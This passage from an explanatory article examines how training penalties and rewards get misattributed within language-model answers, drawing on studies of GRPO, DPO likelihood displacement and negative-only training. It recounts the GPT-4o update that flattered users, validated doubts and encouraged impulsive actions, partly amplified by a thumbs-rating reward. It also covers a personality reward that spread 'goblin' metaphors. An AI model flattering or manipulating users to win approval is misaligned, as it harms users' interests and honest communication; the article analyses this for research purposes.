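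More than one part of a response may also be a reasonable place to put the blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that people agree less about some failure steps because the choice depends on their perspective. It therefore scores a ranked list of possible steps instead of accepting only one. The same approach would suit a contradiction between two sentences, where either sentence could be blamed.

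None of the benchmarks described here pairs a real user's thumbs-down with the passage that user disliked. CH-Wang and colleagues' data come closest, but their annotators only imagined being the users. A developer could collect the missing data by asking a random sample of people who click thumbs-down to tap the sentence that bothered them. If users rate 0.6% of answers, a fifth of those ratings are negative, and one in ten of the users asked taps a sentence, collecting 1,000 examples would take about eight million answers, even if everyone who clicked thumbs-down were asked. The form would also need a "nothing in particular" option, so that users annoyed by something else, such as a slow connection, don't have to pick a sentence.

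## What does a model learn when blame falls on the wrong part?

If training penalises all five sentences of the rice answer for the thumbs-down, it may make the sound advice on cooling and reheating less likely. It may also change the probability of words that aren't in the answer, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. If a harmless feature often accompanies good or bad ratings, the model may learn to use or avoid that feature generally.

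Most of the evidence on the first two effects comes from math problems and from AI agents that search for information, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. There is much less evidence from human ratings.

### Sound steps in failed answers

Failed solutions to mathematics problems often begin with correct steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions that models had written during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average these correct steps made up 34% of the solution's steps. Under uniform credit, they get the same penalty as the error. These figures are estimates, because Liu and colleagues used a process reward model to find the first error. The figures also leave out any correct steps after the error, like the reheating advice in the rice answer.

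Some failed attempts have openings worth keeping. Liu and colleagues had a model try each of 30 contest problems 32 times, cut the failed attempts just before their first error, and had the model write 32 new endings from each cut. The new endings produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed on every original attempt. The comparison slightly favors the openings, because 32 failed attempts can supply up to 1,024 new endings, and some of the successes may have come from the extra tries.

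Their training method, VPPO, gives correct solutions a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the part before the first error gets 0.5 and everything from the error onwards gets 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose six of eight rice answers are good, and both bad ones have 90 sound tokens before the false sentence. The average is 0.81, so the sound opening still gets −0.31, and the rest of the answer gets −0.81. For models that already write good openings, Liu and colleagues raise the opening's negative values to zero. But the two reheating sentences get the same −0.81 as the false one, although they don't depend on it.

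On eight sets of mathematics problems, VPPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO with three models (35.4% vs. 33.7%, 38.0% vs. 36.6% and 44.8% vs. 42.9%). A method that blended the process reward model's average step score into a single reward for the whole solution did worse than GRPO with all three. Keeping the location of the step scores seems to have mattered, since the scores alone don't explain the gain.

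When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error, the model began splitting its work into many small steps, because this made more of the text count as correct. They fixed this by leaving the last part of the text before the error unrewarded.

A similar problem affects search agents, which are language models that answer a question by running several searches and reading the results. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated that 43.97% of the search steps that GRPO penalised in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct. They counted a step as probably correct if successful attempts at the same question had also retrieved every document it found. They checked 100 such steps by hand and judged 89 helpful. Early searches were more likely to get an undeserved penalty, because a later mistake could make the answer wrong.

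Wu and colleagues' method reduces a step's penalty in proportion to the share of its documents that successful attempts also found. Together with two other changes, it raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 49.15 to 56.70. When they halved the penalty on every search step, right or wrong, instead of reducing it proportionally, the average was 55.1, so only about 1.6 of the 7.6 points gained depended on which steps the method spared. The baseline was also weak, because ordinary training broke down early and they had to score a version saved before that point.

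The breakdown is the most extreme case of training against sound text. After 58 of 205 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's reward had dropped well below its peak, and it did not recover. Its answers turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, and later into endless repetition. Wu and colleagues think this happened because penalties outweighed positive advantages for almost all of training. Failed attempts were mostly written in normal, grammatical language, so penalizing them kept pushing the model away from such language. Their experiments support this. When they scaled up the positive advantages at the final answer to match the penalties, the share of nearly meaningless outputs fell from 6.7% to zero. On a smaller model, making the positive advantages weaker than the penalties led to collapse again.

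Agents that use other tools can also be penalized for trying to recover from a mistake. When a tool call fails, an agent often tries again, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found more of these retries in failed attempts than in successful ones. Each retry in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the original error, even if the retry works. The agent can still learn to retry, because uniform credit is right on average over enough fresh attempts. Retrying will become more likely if it leads to success more often than stopping does. But *InT* (2026) warns that in solutions with hundreds of steps, the noise from misplaced credit can overwhelm the learning signal.

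### How a penalty changes other words

Penalising one token also changes the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written instead. Suppose that after "for three", the model gives "months" a probability of 0.7, "days" 0.2 and "weeks" 0.1. It writes "weeks", and the answer gets a thumbs-down.

A model first calculates a number called a logit for every token, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, one unit of penalty on token $k$ changes the logits by

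$$\Delta z_k = -(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_v = p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The logits of "months", "days" and "weeks" therefore change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The new probabilities are in the proportions

$$0.7\,e^{0.7} : 0.2\,e^{0.2} : 0.1\,e^{-0.9} \;=\; 1.41 : 0.24 : 0.04$$

which gives about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The penalty has made "weeks" much less likely, as intended. But "days", the only correct word of the three, has also fallen, although the model never wrote it and nobody objected to it. Its logit went up, but the logit of "months" went up more, so the most dangerous of the three answers gained all the probability that the other two lost.

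The result is quite different if "weeks" was the model's favourite to begin with:

| Next word | "Weeks" unlikely: before | After the penalty | "Weeks" likely: before | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| months | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| days | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| weeks | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

In the second case, both alternatives gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the general pattern the squeezing effect. After a penalty, the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, and the less likely the penalised output was, the more probability the rest lose. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses.

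Fresh samples correct part of the problem. The model in the first case writes "months" seven times as often as "weeks", and if users object to both, "days" gains probability on average. But if the words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 were both acceptable, the less likely one would lose probability even with unlimited ratings, because the average update has the same direction as the single penalty above and a tenth of its size.

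The example also leaves out that a real network shares parameters across positions and questions, so a penalty can affect sentences that have nothing to do with storage times.

### When the better answer becomes less likely

Training on pairs of answers often makes the preferred answer less likely, though it is meant to do the opposite. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because DPO and similar methods depend only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −12 while the other's falls from −11 to −20, the gap grows from 1 to 8. This satisfies the training objective even though both answers have become less likely.

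Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen with a single question and one-word answers. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with and trained them by DPO to prefer one word to another. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. The shift was harmless in other cases. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the words that became more likely were variants such as lowercase "yes".

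Their explanation depends on how a model represents words. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the token's logit measures how well this vector matches the model's internal state. For a single question with one-word answers, training changes each token's log-probability in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for every token. Here $y^+$ is the preferred word, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and the brackets stand for multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results.

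An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose vectors have two entries, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), and the formula then gives +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves towards agreement.

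The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. Each chatbot wrote two responses to each request, a judge model labelled them as refusals or not, and refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. In many of these pairs, training penalised a good refusal for being slightly worse than the other. After DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training.

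Pairs do the most harm when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. To measure this, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over all positions of each answer, giving $H^+$ for the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Across three models, groups of pairs with higher scores reduced the probability of the preferred answers more, while groups with the lowest scores increased it. The number of differences in wording did not predict the reductions. A developer therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a pair is risky, even if the only difference is "three days" in one answer and "three weeks" in the other.

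When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also raised them, but by less. The researchers point out that DPO has often improved chatbots' general ability to follow instructions, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary cases.

This evidence is the closest to human ratings among the studies of side effects, but it comes from pairs of answers, and other models supplied the labels in the refusal experiment. A single thumbs-down has no preferred answer to displace. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO, which trains directly on unpaired labels, but list it among the variants that later work could examine.

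### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO also trains against wrong answers while training toward similar right ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. They had a model write eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions, and reset the model before the next problem.

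Deng and colleagues tested three models. After updates that included penalties, one model became less likely to produce the correct solutions on a substantial share of the problems. For the other two, the likelihood often barely changed. When the researchers repeated the updates without penalties, the likelihood of the correct solutions rose several times as much on many problems. Penalties did help one of the models on some problems.

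The correct solutions gained least when the wrong ones were nearly right. In one problem, the model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. In another case, the final answer was correct but in the wrong format. Nearly everything in such a solution also appears in a correct one, so penalising all of it also penalises much of the correct solution.

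Deng and colleagues estimated how much the penalty on each token $k'$ of a wrong solution harms the correct ones:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_k \alpha_{k,k'}\, \langle h_k^+, h_{k'}^- \rangle$$

The sum covers every token $k$ of the correct solutions. The vectors $h_k^+$ and $h_{k'}^-$ are the model's internal states just before it writes tokens $k$ and $k'$, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar its prediction errors are at those points. In the problem about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were part of correct reasoning, scored highly.

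Removing the penalty from the high-scoring tokens made the correct solutions more likely in all three models. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little, so the choice of tokens mattered. In full training runs, reducing the penalty on the high-scoring tokens raised average accuracy on five tests by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over GRPO. These gains are less certain because some of the tests are very small and the full runs had no random-token control. For the model with the largest gain, accuracy fell on two of the five tests.

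Removing every penalty made the trained model worse, at 39.8% compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned something useful from the penalties, even though they were also applied to sound steps.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found similar effects in search agents. It also found that they are worse when the wrong response was unlikely, as in the first case of the "weeks" example, or when the model represents the wrong response much like a correct one.

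### Why training on failures alone can work

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only with penalties on whole answers can improve almost as much as with ordinary training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. In one version, they discarded every correct solution and gave every token of every wrong one a reward of −1. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

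| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Wrong solutions, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only on wrong solutions came within a percentage point of GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and kept the model's solutions more varied. When trained only on correct solutions, the model concentrated on a few ways of solving each problem, so extra attempts helped less.

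Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the logit formula from the "weeks" example. A penalty barely changes a token that the model was nearly certain of, which protects ordinary grammar and common phrases. It raises the logits of the alternatives according to the probability the model already gave them. A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, though, as happened with "days". Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop too.

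These results are compatible with the evidence that penalties harm sound text, partly because the studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues looked at particular correct solutions after one update, while Zhu and colleagues looked at accuracy after many. Some correct solutions can become less likely even as correct solutions as a whole become more likely. Both groups also report that removing all the penalties makes the trained model worse.

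The conditions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were also favourable. The model wrote fresh solutions throughout training, so its penalties fell mostly on mistakes it made often. As the right-hand side of the "weeks" table shows, penalising a likely mistake tends to make the alternatives more likely. Fresh solutions also allow undeserved penalties on harmless tokens to cancel out, even when training ignores successes. This cancelling works best with a lot of data, and each round of training used more than 8,000 solutions.

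The model could also solve 96.9% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts before any training, so probability taken from a wrong solution could shift to a correct one. By contrast, if a model has learned that cooked rice keeps for weeks, a penalty on "three weeks" may only shift probability to "two weeks".

Training on wrong solutions alone helped at first, but after hundreds of updates it made the model noticeably worse. Including correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. This fits the collapse of the search agents, where penalties dominated for too long. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known to be strong at mathematics, and they say other model families may behave differently.

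Findings also seem to conflict on which failures are worth learning from. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research showing that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, but Deng and colleagues found that near misses do the most harm to correct solutions. Both findings are plausible, because a near miss isolates the fault better than any other failure but also contains the most correct text. Placing the blame correctly should therefore matter most for near misses.

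User ratings meet few of these favourable conditions. They are scarce, they often concern answers from an older version of the model, and no program can confirm that a disliked answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a reward model scores the answers instead, the sign of the training signal can depend on the other answers in the batch. A sound answer may get a penalty only because the others scored higher. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot could safely learn from thumbs-down ratings alone.

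### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure involving thumbs data is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases.

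OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, but none specifically measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so they are unlikely to catch a fault that users reward. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

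The episode shows that rating data can be risky, particularly when it gains influence at the expense of other signals. It doesn't show that misplaced blame within answers was the cause, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how training divided the ratings among words. More accurate credit assignment might even have made things worse. If users gave a thumbs-up because an answer flattered them, a perfect method would have credited the flattering sentences, and the model would have learned flattery faster.

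### How rewards spread a verbal habit

OpenAI's models developed an odd habit that the company traced to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then took responses that its models had written to the same tasks during training and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses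 with these words.

This is misplaced credit, the positive counterpart of misplaced blame. OpenAI wanted to reward a playful style, but the credit went to particular words that often came with it. The scores came from a training reward for the personality, not from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Like the reward model that marks down a harmless closing line, this reward consistently scored responses on the wrong feature.

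OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the models' responses as examples for later training. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The habit could therefore continue in GPT-5.5, even though that model never launched with the Nerdy personality.

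OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

A misplaced penalty might spread in the same way, but it would be much harder to notice. People complained about the goblins because they could see them. If training made a chatbot less likely to tell people to cool rice quickly, users would see only a slightly shorter answer.
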